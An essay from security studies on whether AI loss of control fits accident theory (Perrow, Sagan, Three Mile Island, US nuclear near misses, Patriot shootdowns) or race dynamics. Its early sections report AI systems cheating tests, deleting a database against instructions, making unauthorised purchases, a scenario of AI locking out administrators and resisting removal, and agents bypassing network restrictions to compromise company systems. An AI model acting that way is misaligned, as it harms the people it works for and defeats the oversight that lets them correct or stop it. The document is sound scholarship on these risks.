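# AI loss of control in security studies: accident, by-product of a race, or something else

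## The worry about losing control of AI and the state-centred view of security

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, either temporarily or permanently. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised this worry in the early days of computing. Scholars in security studies, the branch of political science that deals with war, threats and the use of force, have mostly asked what AI allows states to do to each other. It is an open question whether their approach can also cover loss of control, where the threat comes from the AI system and every state may lose.

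### States as actors, weapons as tools

Security studies took shape as an academic field after 1945, when nuclear weapons made it urgent to understand how wars begin and how threats can prevent them. Its main subjects have been deterrence, alliances, arms races and arms control, and in all of them the actors are states. This focus makes sense because states own nearly all of the large arsenals, and no authority above them can enforce a promise or rescue a victim. Each state must therefore protect itself while guessing what the others intend. A theory built on these facts can explain a lot, including why two countries with no particular quarrel still arm against each other.

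The state-centred view assumes that states are the actors that matter, and that their interests and fears explain security outcomes. Not everyone in the field holds this view, and scholars have also written about terrorist groups, private companies, climate change and the safety of individuals, especially since the end of the Cold War. But it remains the usual starting point for questions about rivalry between great powers, and much of the field's writing on AI starts there too.

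The state-centred view treats weapons as equipment. To judge how a new missile affects the chances of peace, scholars ask who has it, how many they have, and whether it favours the side that strikes first. They don't ask whether the missile has goals. Applying the same approach to AI gives the tool view, in which AI changes what human actors can do but is not itself an actor. This view leads to familiar questions about faster targeting, better cyberattacks, richer economies and which country gains these advantages first. The tool view has a strong record because it fitted every earlier military technology, even naval mines, which explode without a human firing them but have no goals.

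It is possible to hold either assumption without the other. A scholar of terrorism gives up the state-centred view but keeps the tool view, because a bomb is a tool whether a terrorist or an army uses it. Someone could also accept that an AI system acts on its own goals and still think that the decisions of states determine the outcome.

### Misalignment

Misalignment challenges the view of AI as a tool. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. During training, the system produces outputs, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers to make similar outputs more likely. What developers want is often hard to score, so they score a proxy, something close to what they want.

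The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, gives a simple example. Suppose developers want a system that answers questions correctly. Because checking every answer is slow, they ask people to judge the answers and reward the system for those that people accept. People tend to accept correct answers, but they also tend to accept wrong answers that sound right. In an experiment the report describes, this kind of feedback made AI systems better at convincing the human evaluators but no more likely to be correct. Nobody had written faulty code or intended harm. The training improved what it rewarded, which was acceptance by the evaluators rather than correctness.

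An AI agent can also learn the wrong thing from a sound reward. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity, meaning a system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. Saying that such a system has a "goal" does not imply that it is conscious or has feelings. Misalignment in this sense is common, and most of it is harmless. The worry grows with ability, because a more capable system has more ways of reaching a result and more ways of keeping people from interfering. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. If a superintelligent system had the wrong goal, its developers might not get a second attempt.

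### Loss of control and its degrees

Official definitions of loss of control share a core but differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes in full, describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment as one of several possible sources. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly in 2025, uses nearly the same words in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio and colleagues use a much stricter definition, which requires that one or more general-purpose systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible.

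Under the broad wording, an AI system that cheats on a test has arguably escaped reliable direction, and such failures are very common. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, accepts this and treats loss of control as a matter of degree. No incident reported so far meets the narrow wording. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it for that reason, to keep lesser failures out of plans for catastrophe.

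Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a way to keep both ends in view. Apollo Research is an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and its playbook divides the range into three degrees:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. In one case a coding system wiped a company's production database after receiving explicit instructions to change nothing. In another, an OpenAI agent bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
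- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage and are hard to contain, though people can do it at a price. In one published scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports barely function until people take the affected systems offline. The AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
- Strict loss of control covers events of the greatest severity that nobody can ever reverse, above all human extinction.

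In the playbook, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) based these degrees on a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these fell under bounded loss of control and four, all of them extinctions, under strict. A threshold of about $1.4 billion in economic damage separates deviation from the other degrees. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment that counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. None of the concrete scenarios fell below the threshold, so they argue that deviation is not loss of control proper.

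The three degrees are useful, but the line between the lower two is less precise than a dollar figure suggests. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs roughly $30 billion, some twenty times the threshold, so a line at $5 billion or $20 billion would have fitted the literature equally well. Stix and colleagues also use the same cost estimate to measure both severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). A system that nobody could switch off but that had so far done little damage would have no proper place on their chart, although humans would plainly have lost control of it. The strict degree also has a gap, because humanity could lose control permanently and survive in a marginal position, an outcome that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* counts among those from which there is no return. It seems best to define loss of control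 by whether people can direct, correct and stop the system, and to use the degrees to describe the extent of the consequences when they cannot.

The worry about losing control of AI does not depend on superintelligence. Stix and colleagues note that some writers tie loss of control to superintelligence, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that sufficient disruption by AI can leave humans without control even if no AI gains any.

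Loss of control is distinct from misuse, or malicious use, which is the intentional use of AI to cause harm. A criminal who breaks into a bank with an AI system's help is still in control of the system. Misuse can turn into loss of control, however. A person might instruct a system to undermine human control and then find that it no longer obeys them either. It becomes loss of control when nobody, including the culprit, can stop the system.

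Malfunction is harder to separate from loss of control because the term is so broad. Bengio and colleagues define it as the failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended, so they classify loss of control as a malfunction. But they distinguish it from ordinary failures of reliability, such as an invented fact or botched code. After an ordinary malfunction, the operator notices the error, switches the system off and repairs it. In loss of control, switching the system off and repairing it no longer work. Stix and colleagues add that loss of control could result from either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", one with no misaligned goal behind it, so misalignment is a possible cause of loss of control rather than another name for it.

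According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control requires three conditions: the system must be able to undermine control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the access to do harm. In February 2026, they judged that existing systems were not yet capable enough. The UN panel's brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that between May and July that year, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said that all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system. People halted the agents, and the panel did not go as far as predicting a severe loss of control.

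The state-centred view clearly applies to the last of the three conditions, because governments and companies decide where to deploy AI and do so under competitive pressure. It applies much less clearly to the second condition, since a training run can produce a propensity that no state wanted.

### When a redescription succeeds

Researchers can fit a new worry into their field by describing it in terms they already use. This is often right, because many new dangers are old ones involving new technology, and a familiar description lets researchers draw on decades of evidence and existing remedies. The risk is that they overlook the part of the worry that doesn't fit.

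The summer's events have already produced a dispute of this kind. The UN panel discussed them mainly as a case of misalignment. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reply in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that a company failed to oversee its own systems, and that corporate liability is the established tool for such failures. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident as a security problem and only later as one of misalignment. The parties largely agree on the facts, but the description chosen affects whether the effort afterwards goes into lawsuits, network security or the way companies train their models.

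Three tests help to judge such a redescription. One is whether somebody who accepts it would point to the same causes as somebody who holds the original worry. One way to check is to imagine the named cause gone and ask whether the danger would remain. Better oversight at OpenAI might well have kept the agents inside their test environment. But if the panel is right about training, the company would still have had agents inclined to look for a way out, so poor oversight would be only one of the causes.

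Another way to test the two descriptions is to compare their predictions, which may differ even if both descriptions fit past events. If corporate negligence is the whole explanation, problems should occur mainly at careless companies and become less common as those companies take more care. If training itself produces the wrong goals, careful companies should have some of these problems too, and perhaps more as their systems improve.

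The remaining test of the redescription is whether the remedies it implies would work. This test matters most to a government, but it is also the easiest to pass with a mistaken account of the cause. Keeping a system off the internet during testing helps whether its designers were careless or its goals were wrong, so the remedy's success is weak evidence for either cause. A remedy can also work on present systems and fail on later ones. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leaves open whether today's safeguards will hold once agents can understand them and plan around them.

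These tests do not depend on the original worry being correct. If misalignment is easy to prevent, a description that leaves it out loses very little, and a defender of the state-centred view could fairly call the omission an improvement. The answer may also depend on how severe the loss of control is, since a description that works well for a wiped database may not work for a system that nobody can ever switch off.

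Security studies can redescribe loss of control in two ways while keeping the view of AI as a tool. One treats it as an accident of the kind that Charles Perrow and Scott Sagan studied in organizations running hazardous technology, including nuclear weapons. On this account, complicated systems and fallible organizations produce the disaster, and no person or machine has to intend it.

The other view treats loss of control as the result of a race, in which states or companies cut back on safety work to stay ahead of rivals they fear. One competitor's haste also endangers everyone else, and this danger to others is called a race externality. Because each competitor leaves it out of its decisions, each runs more risk than they would all choose together.

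## What counts as an accident: Perrow, Sagan and nuclear weapons

In ordinary speech, an accident is a harmful event that nobody intended. Security scholars who call AI loss of control an accident borrow a theory that goes further: some systems will sooner or later produce serious accidents even if everyone who designs and runs them does good work. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this theory after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and set it out in full in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

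### Complexity and coupling

Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures and operators all sometimes fail, so engineers add alarms, buffers and backups, which deal with most failures. Occasionally, though, two or more failures that may each be trivial combine in a way no designer foresaw and defeat the safeguards. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia article on the theory, traces this vulnerability to two properties of a system.

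Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily understand. It tends to be high where one component serves several others, where processes feed back on themselves, and where operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, a fault in the later stage can disrupt the earlier one. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where failures at different points do not interact in surprising ways.

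Tight coupling means that a disturbance in one part of a system quickly spreads to the others. The process cannot be delayed, its steps come in a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A university is loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

A system can have either property without the other, so Perrow arranged familiar systems on a chart with four cells:

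| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms |

Perrow is concerned with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where operators face a failure they do not understand and have no time to work it out. He calls this a system accident, or normal accident. It is "normal" because the possibility is built into the system, not because such accidents happen often. A dam can also fail catastrophically, but engineers can understand the failure even when they cannot stop it.

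Perrow applies the term "normal accident" narrowly. Most accidents, even in nuclear plants, come from the failure of a single component, and more care could have prevented them. Perrow excludes the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Bhopal chemical disaster because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each. *Normal Accidents*, an essay in The Montreal Review, also excludes Fukushima and reserves the term for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe. Pressure to produce more or faster makes small failures more common and gives them more chances to combine, but the theory does not depend on it, and the purest case has none. A normal accident therefore differs from a disaster that competitors cause by cutting corners.

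Perrow also doubted that better management could solve the problem. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because responses must be fast and only the top of the organization can see the whole system. But if the system is also complex, operators need freedom to act on their own judgment, because only those closest to a strange combination of faults have much chance of understanding it. An organization can hardly provide both at once. Perrow therefore recommended redesigning, scaling back or giving up systems that could kill hundreds of people in one accident.

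### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the sequence in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure in the cooling system rose and a relief valve opened to release it, also as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape as steam.

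The operators thought the valve had shut because of a light on the control panel, which showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of what the cooling system held.

No instrument measured the water level around the reactor core. The operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that regulates pressure, and that level was rising. They were trained never to let this tank fill completely, because that could damage the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. This would have been sensible if the core had been covered with water. At one stage, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, more than 800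 gallons a minute were leaving the system and 50 were coming in.

So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off. Elsewhere in the plant, two valves that workers had closed for a routine test were still shut. Over half the core melted, and Perrow believes all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen the problem. Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people nearby received, on average, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

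Perrow identifies four failures behind the accident, three of which had happened before, and argues that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. A presidential commission put most of the blame on the operators, while consultants to the NRC blamed the design of the equipment, the way it presented information, and the training and procedures.

It is less clear whether the accident was unpreventable. Perrow recounts in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and that the operators there had also cut back the cooling water. Their plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, and they found the fault before it did any damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built both reactors, then proposed warning every plant with the same equipment. The proposal circulated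 inside the company for more than a year, and the warning went out only after Three Mile Island.

Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist of accidents, offered a different kind of explanation from Perrow's technological one in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). The delayed warning is good evidence for those who doubt Perrow's explanation. Perrow replies that the warning stood out only in hindsight. The staff who neglected it had other urgent safety work, and the NRC was receiving about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety. The new instructions, which told operators to keep the water on, proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and the experts largely reversed them. These points explain how competent people missed the warning, but they do not show that a better organization would have missed it too.

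### High-reliability organizations

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that seemed to be better at avoiding accidents. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* names the founders as Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts herself, and says Karl Weick of the University of Texas soon joined them. Whereas Perrow had mostly studied accidents, the Berkeley researchers observed ordinary work in places such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, where serious failures were rare despite great hazards. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* credits this close observation of normal operations with reviving the study of hazardous organizations.

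Their central claim was that an organization can be more rational than the people in it. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions that these researchers thought such organizations share:

- Leaders put the avoidance of serious failures first and make this clear to everyone.
- Important functions have backups, both in equipment and in people.
- Those closest to a problem have the authority to act on it.
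- Recruitment and constant training maintain a strong culture of safety.
- The organization learns from accidents and near misses, and rehearses failures that have not yet happened.

Weick and colleagues later wrote that members of such organizations are preoccupied with failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to day-to-day operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to whoever knows most about the problem.

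Aircraft carriers seem to escape Perrow's dilemma about central control. They have a strict chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), the systems engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues explain why this arrangement may not work elsewhere. These sailors can call off a landing but cannot order one, and calling off a landing at sea almost always leaves the aircraft safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft.

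Leveson and colleagues also object that the researchers picked organizations with good records and looked for what these had in common, without showing that the shared practices caused the good records. The organizations had other advantages, such as slowly changing technology that their staff understood almost completely. The carriers were on peacetime exercises, so a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without much consequence. Few companies that compete on new products work under such conditions.

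### Sagan's test on US nuclear forces

The political scientist Scott Sagan brought the dispute into security studies with *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which used the history of US nuclear weapons to test the two theories against each other. The case was a good test because there were good reasons to apply either theory. The weapons belonged to disciplined, well-funded organizations with strong reasons to be careful. But the command system was necessarily complex, and its designers had coupled it tightly so that the United States could retaliate promptly under attack.

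Both theories could explain why no accidental nuclear war had happened, so Sagan needed other evidence. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his book-length debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, sets out how the theories differ. If high-reliability theory is right, backups should catch errors, organizations should correct their procedures after a scare, and a disciplined culture should keep people within the rules. If normal accident theory is right, near misses should be more common than the public record suggests, safeguards should cause some of them, and organizations should learn little from them. Purcell's review of Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*, published under the same title, lists the episodes Sagan examined: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the early-warning system in the period after it, and the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland. Sagan used a later nuclear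 alert, in 1973, to check whether the military had learned anything.

Safety failed in different ways in three incidents during the Cuban missile crisis. In one, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. The missile was an Atlas, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack. Arming the nine missiles and launching the tenth were both routine decisions, but the combination was dangerous.

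On 28 October the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) received a warning that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Officers learned that the warning was false only when no explosion followed. A radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba, and the control room mistook it for a real one.

During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana deliberately rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately on their own, a serious breach of the safety rules. An investigation followed the crisis, but someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

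### Why safeguards can backfire

Sagan's best-known argument concerns redundancy, or adding backups in case something fails. The clearest example is at Thule, where the United States had built a radar station to detect Soviet missiles. SAC worried that if the link to the radar went dead, it would not know whether the cause was a communications fault or the start of an attack. NORAD therefore placed sensors at the base to detect a nuclear explosion. SAC also wanted its own source of information, so it kept a B-52 circling overhead, whose crew could see whether the base was still there.

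A single accident could have made all three sources of information point to a Soviet attack, even though a false alarm from three separate sources seems very unlikely. The bombers on this mission belonged to a force that stayed in the air ready for war, and they carried thermonuclear bombs. If one had crashed on the base and a bomb had gone off, the radar link would have gone dead, the sensors would have registered a nuclear explosion, and the bomber would have stopped answering its radio. Engineers call this a common-mode error, meaning that one cause defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

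Sagan found that nobody at the Pentagon or at SAC headquarters had thought of this possibility. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs did crash near Thule, though without a nuclear explosion. The government ended the airborne alert, but SAC kept planning to fly armed bombers over the base in future crises.

Sagan later wrote a paper on guards at nuclear sites, which *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) recommends and extends. Sagan's paper adds two ways people's behaviour can cancel out the benefit of a backup. One is social shirking, where each guard relaxes because others are also on watch, and the other is overcompensation, where people who feel better protected take more risks. Leveson and colleagues describe something similar before the Challenger disaster. The shuttle's booster joints had a second rubber seal in case the first failed, which helped persuade managers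 to launch in cold weather. The first seal then failed, and this caused the second to fail too.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Such a simulation shows that backups can backfire, but not how often they do. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, says that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Bunn adds that Sagan acknowledges this.

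Leveson and colleagues suggest that backups work well against random failures of single parts but badly against errors in the design as a whole. They note that redundancy is one of the least effective ways to make a system safe, and that removing the hazard or loosening the coupling is often better. For example, an unarmed aircraft could have watched over Thule without creating the new danger.

Sagan gives a partly political explanation for why organizations keep adding safeguards anyway. After an accident, leaders need to be seen to act, and a new layer of protection also gives some unit more staff, money and independence. SAC wanted the bomber over Thule partly to control the warning itself.

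### Blame, secrecy and learning

High-reliability theory relies heavily on organizations learning from their mistakes, but Sagan thinks internal politics often prevents this. When something goes wrong, leaders have good reason to blame a junior operator, because doing so clears them of responsibility and firing an operator costs less than changing a procedure. Junior staff know this and avoid reporting incidents when they can. The strong culture that high-reliability theorists value can make matters worse, because people who are proud of their organization may dismiss critics and protect its reputation, even by covering up mistakes.

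The incidents of 1962 fit this account. Higher commanders either did not hear about the problems or did not recognize them, and the military left the procedures unchanged. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, US commands went on alert again and repeated accident-prone operations from the earlier crisis.

Sagan concluded that normal accident theory fitted the record better, but did not accuse the military of incompetence. He writes in the book's closing passage (reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*) that these organizations did worse than the public knew but still performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected." He attributed the remaining danger to limits that no organization could remove. In *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for a conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, Borrie (2014) later applied the same reasoning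 to nuclear alert and launch systems generally, and disputed the assumption that these weapons have never come close to being used.

This conclusion challenges the state-centred view. Waltz argued that new nuclear states would take good care of their weapons because doing so was plainly in their interest. Sagan replied that a state's interest does not determine what its organizations do. They follow routines, compete with each other and pursue their own goals, so a government that wants perfect safety may still not get it.

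### Can the theory be refuted?

Critics often complain that no evidence could count against Perrow's theory. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons for this complaint. An accident may still happen however long a system has run safely, and whether an event counts as a normal accident depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundaries. Leveson and colleagues observe that near misses are ambiguous too. The false warning about Tampa shows how easily the system could mislead its operators, but nobody fired a missile because of it.

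Perrow conceded in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues quote, that the chart may partly reflect how often each kind of system was already known to fail. If so, it can hardly explain those failures. Leveson and colleagues argue that the chart also gives wrong answers. It puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous cell, although no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, and it ranks mining low, although mining has always been dangerous. Perrow can answer the mining example, because most mining accidents are failures of single components, which the theory does not cover. But that answer relies on the theory's narrow scope, and Hopkins complains in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and defines its terms poorly. Hopkins adds that later attempts to include interest groups and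 power replace the theory instead of extending it. This criticism bears on Sagan's version, since the altered evidence at Malmstrom had more to do with people protecting themselves than with complexity or coupling.

Defenders have several replies. Silvast and Kelman accept that the theory may be a truism but would still teach it, because societies go on building hazardous systems as if it were false. Perrow cites a study of chemical plants that measured complexity and coupling directly and supported the theory, which is roughly the kind of test Leveson and colleagues ask for. Perrow has also accepted unwelcome evidence. Many computers failed when the date changed to 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

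The best reply is probably Sagan's method. No one can test whether an accidental war will happen some day. But Sagan could have found in the archives that backups worked as planned and that commanders fixed their procedures after 1962, and in the cases he describes he mostly found the opposite. This is evidence against a confident version of high-reliability theory, though it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe was.

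### Hazards without aims

Despite their disagreements, all these writers are concerned with hazards that have no aims of their own. A stuck valve does not look for a way around safeguards, and a warhead does not behave differently because an inspector is watching. Even Leveson and colleagues, who go furthest in separating accidents from faults, are describing this kind of hazard. Their example is a Mars lander that crashed because its designers had overlooked how its parts would interact, although its landing legs, engines and software had all worked as specified.

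These theories do include deliberate action. The officers at Malmstrom purposely got around their own safety rules, someone then hid the evidence, and guards at nuclear sites are there to stop people acting on a plan. In each case the aims are human. Sagan rejects the idea that a state is a single rational actor, but he still treats the technology as a tool.

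## AI loss of control described as an accident

In the mid-2010s, when armed forces were debating whether to build weapons that choose their own targets, researchers began applying normal accident theory to autonomous machines. They argued that people could lose control of such a machine much as the operators at Three Mile Island lost control of their reactor, with no ill will from anyone and no goal on the machine's part. Extended to AI in general, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

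1. AI systems are opaque, and they interact with their surroundings and with each other in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. They act faster than people can understand a failure and intervene.
3. Systems like this will sooner or later have serious accidents, however careful their operators are.
4. Loss of control of AI is therefore an accident of this type.

The first premise is that AI is interactively complex and the second is that it is tightly coupled, so the third follows if Perrow is right. Writers who describe loss of control as an accident offer quite different kinds of evidence, and some leave out one of the premises.

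### Autonomous weapons

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre compared weapons that select and attack targets on their own with weapons that need a person's approval for each attack. According to Scharre, an operator who is to keep effective control of a machine must be able to predict its behaviour, including where it will fail, and correct it when it misbehaves. The operator has lost control when the machine no longer behaves as intended.

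The possible damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long it takes someone to step in. A machine that waits for approval after each action can do little harm before a person notices. If nobody can observe or reach the machine, it may continue until it runs out of ammunition.

Scharre's definition covers more than the usual worry about AI, which is that nobody can switch it off. Under this definition, a weapon that fires once at the wrong aircraft is out of control even if its crew can switch it off a second later.

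Scharre cites a Soviet false alarm in September 1983 as evidence that automated systems encounter situations nobody planned for. A satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it made no sense for the United States to start a war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

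Scharre's main evidence about speed comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US share prices fell nearly 10 percent in minutes. The first official inquiry blamed a program that took 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally have taken hours, and the way other trading programs reacted to it. Later investigators disputed this account, but it seems clear that automated trading at least made the crash worse. Regulators responded by expanding automatic trading halts, and more than 1,000 of these took effect on one day in August 2015. Scharre points out that no regulator could halt a war in the same way.

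Scharre's military example is the Patriot, a US air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first case, the software classified a British Tornado as a missile aimed at the radar. The equipment that should have recognized the Tornado as friendly did not work, and the operator trusted the software and approved the shot. Just over a week later, another Patriot battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready", either not knowing or forgetting that it was set to fire automatically. The battery launched a missile that hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

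The second shootdown fits Perrow's theory well, since small failures combined in a way nobody had predicted and the crew misunderstood the state of their own system. The first fits less well, because the identification equipment had often performed badly in training, and a Pentagon advisory panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Scharre also counts Challenger and Fukushima as normal accidents, although Perrow excludes both. Scharre's cases show that complex systems fail in surprising ways, but they are weaker evidence that care could not have prevented the failures.

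### Are such accidents inevitable?

Part of the case for the third premise is that a small risk, repeated often enough, makes an accident very likely. The US-led coalition had 60 Patriot batteries in Iraq and flew 41,000 sorties, so the advisory panel estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each encounter independently carries the same small chance *p* of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million and there are two million encounters, that chance is about 86 percent, and it approaches certainty as the number of encounters grows.

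The formula depends on *p* staying constant. If engineers learn from each failure and *p* falls quickly enough, the total chance of an accident can stay well below certainty forever. This is roughly what high-reliability theorists hope for, and Scharre notes that the problems behind the Patriot shootdowns have since been corrected. The formula also does not account for severity, so even if an accident of some kind is almost certain, a catastrophic one may not be.

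Scharre's argument is also limited to machines that do exactly what their programmers told them to do, even when this makes no sense. In a footnote, Scharre sets aside artificial general intelligence, which could adapt to new situations, because it might bring other, more serious problems.

Two later works applied the argument to AI beyond weapons. Matthijs Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'*, argued that even AI built for narrow tasks is often opaque, connected to other systems and deployed in competitive settings, so its failures can spread before people detect them. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, distinguished three kinds of failure:

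- In a failure of robustness, the system meets conditions it cannot handle.
- In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers intended.
- In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it is running.

Failures of specification are a form of misalignment, so by 2021 the description of AI loss of control as an accident already allowed for misalignment as a cause. But Perrow's theory does not explain this cause, because a badly chosen objective can do harm even in a simple system with plenty of slack.

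### Faults that begin in procurement

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both older theories start too late in a system's life. Scholars who apply them to military software look at what happens once a system is in service. Ding looks at how armed forces buy software and how contractors write it, often a decade or more earlier. According to one study of military aviation mishaps, 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety are made at the concept stage.

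US military software projects have usually followed the waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements and a contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system, finishing each stage before starting the next. The people who will operate the system have little say until near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding argues that, as a result, displays are confusing, developers don't learn how crews will really use the system, and known faults remain.

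In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer tracked missiles less accurately the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on that long.

Ding contrasts this approach with the two older ones:

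| Theory | Whose decisions matter most | When they make them | What sets off the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | The armed forces running the system | During design and in operation | A new and unexpected interaction |
| High reliability | The armed forces running the system | After it enters service | Operators' mistakes that escalate |
| Ding's theory | Contractors and senior procurement officials | Years earlier, in the contract and requirements | A predictable fault that nobody fixed |

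Ding tests the theory on three accidents that other writers had explained by complex software or poor training. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The altitude readings on the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display had no indicator of whether the altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings and calculate the change themselves during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. He recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements in only one meeting, which lasted a few hours. The 153-page official report on the shootdown does not mention RCA.

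Some evidence also suggests that this case was a normal accident. Aegis may have automatically reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier, so that the crew asked about the airliner and received data on the Navy plane. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen this and added an alert.

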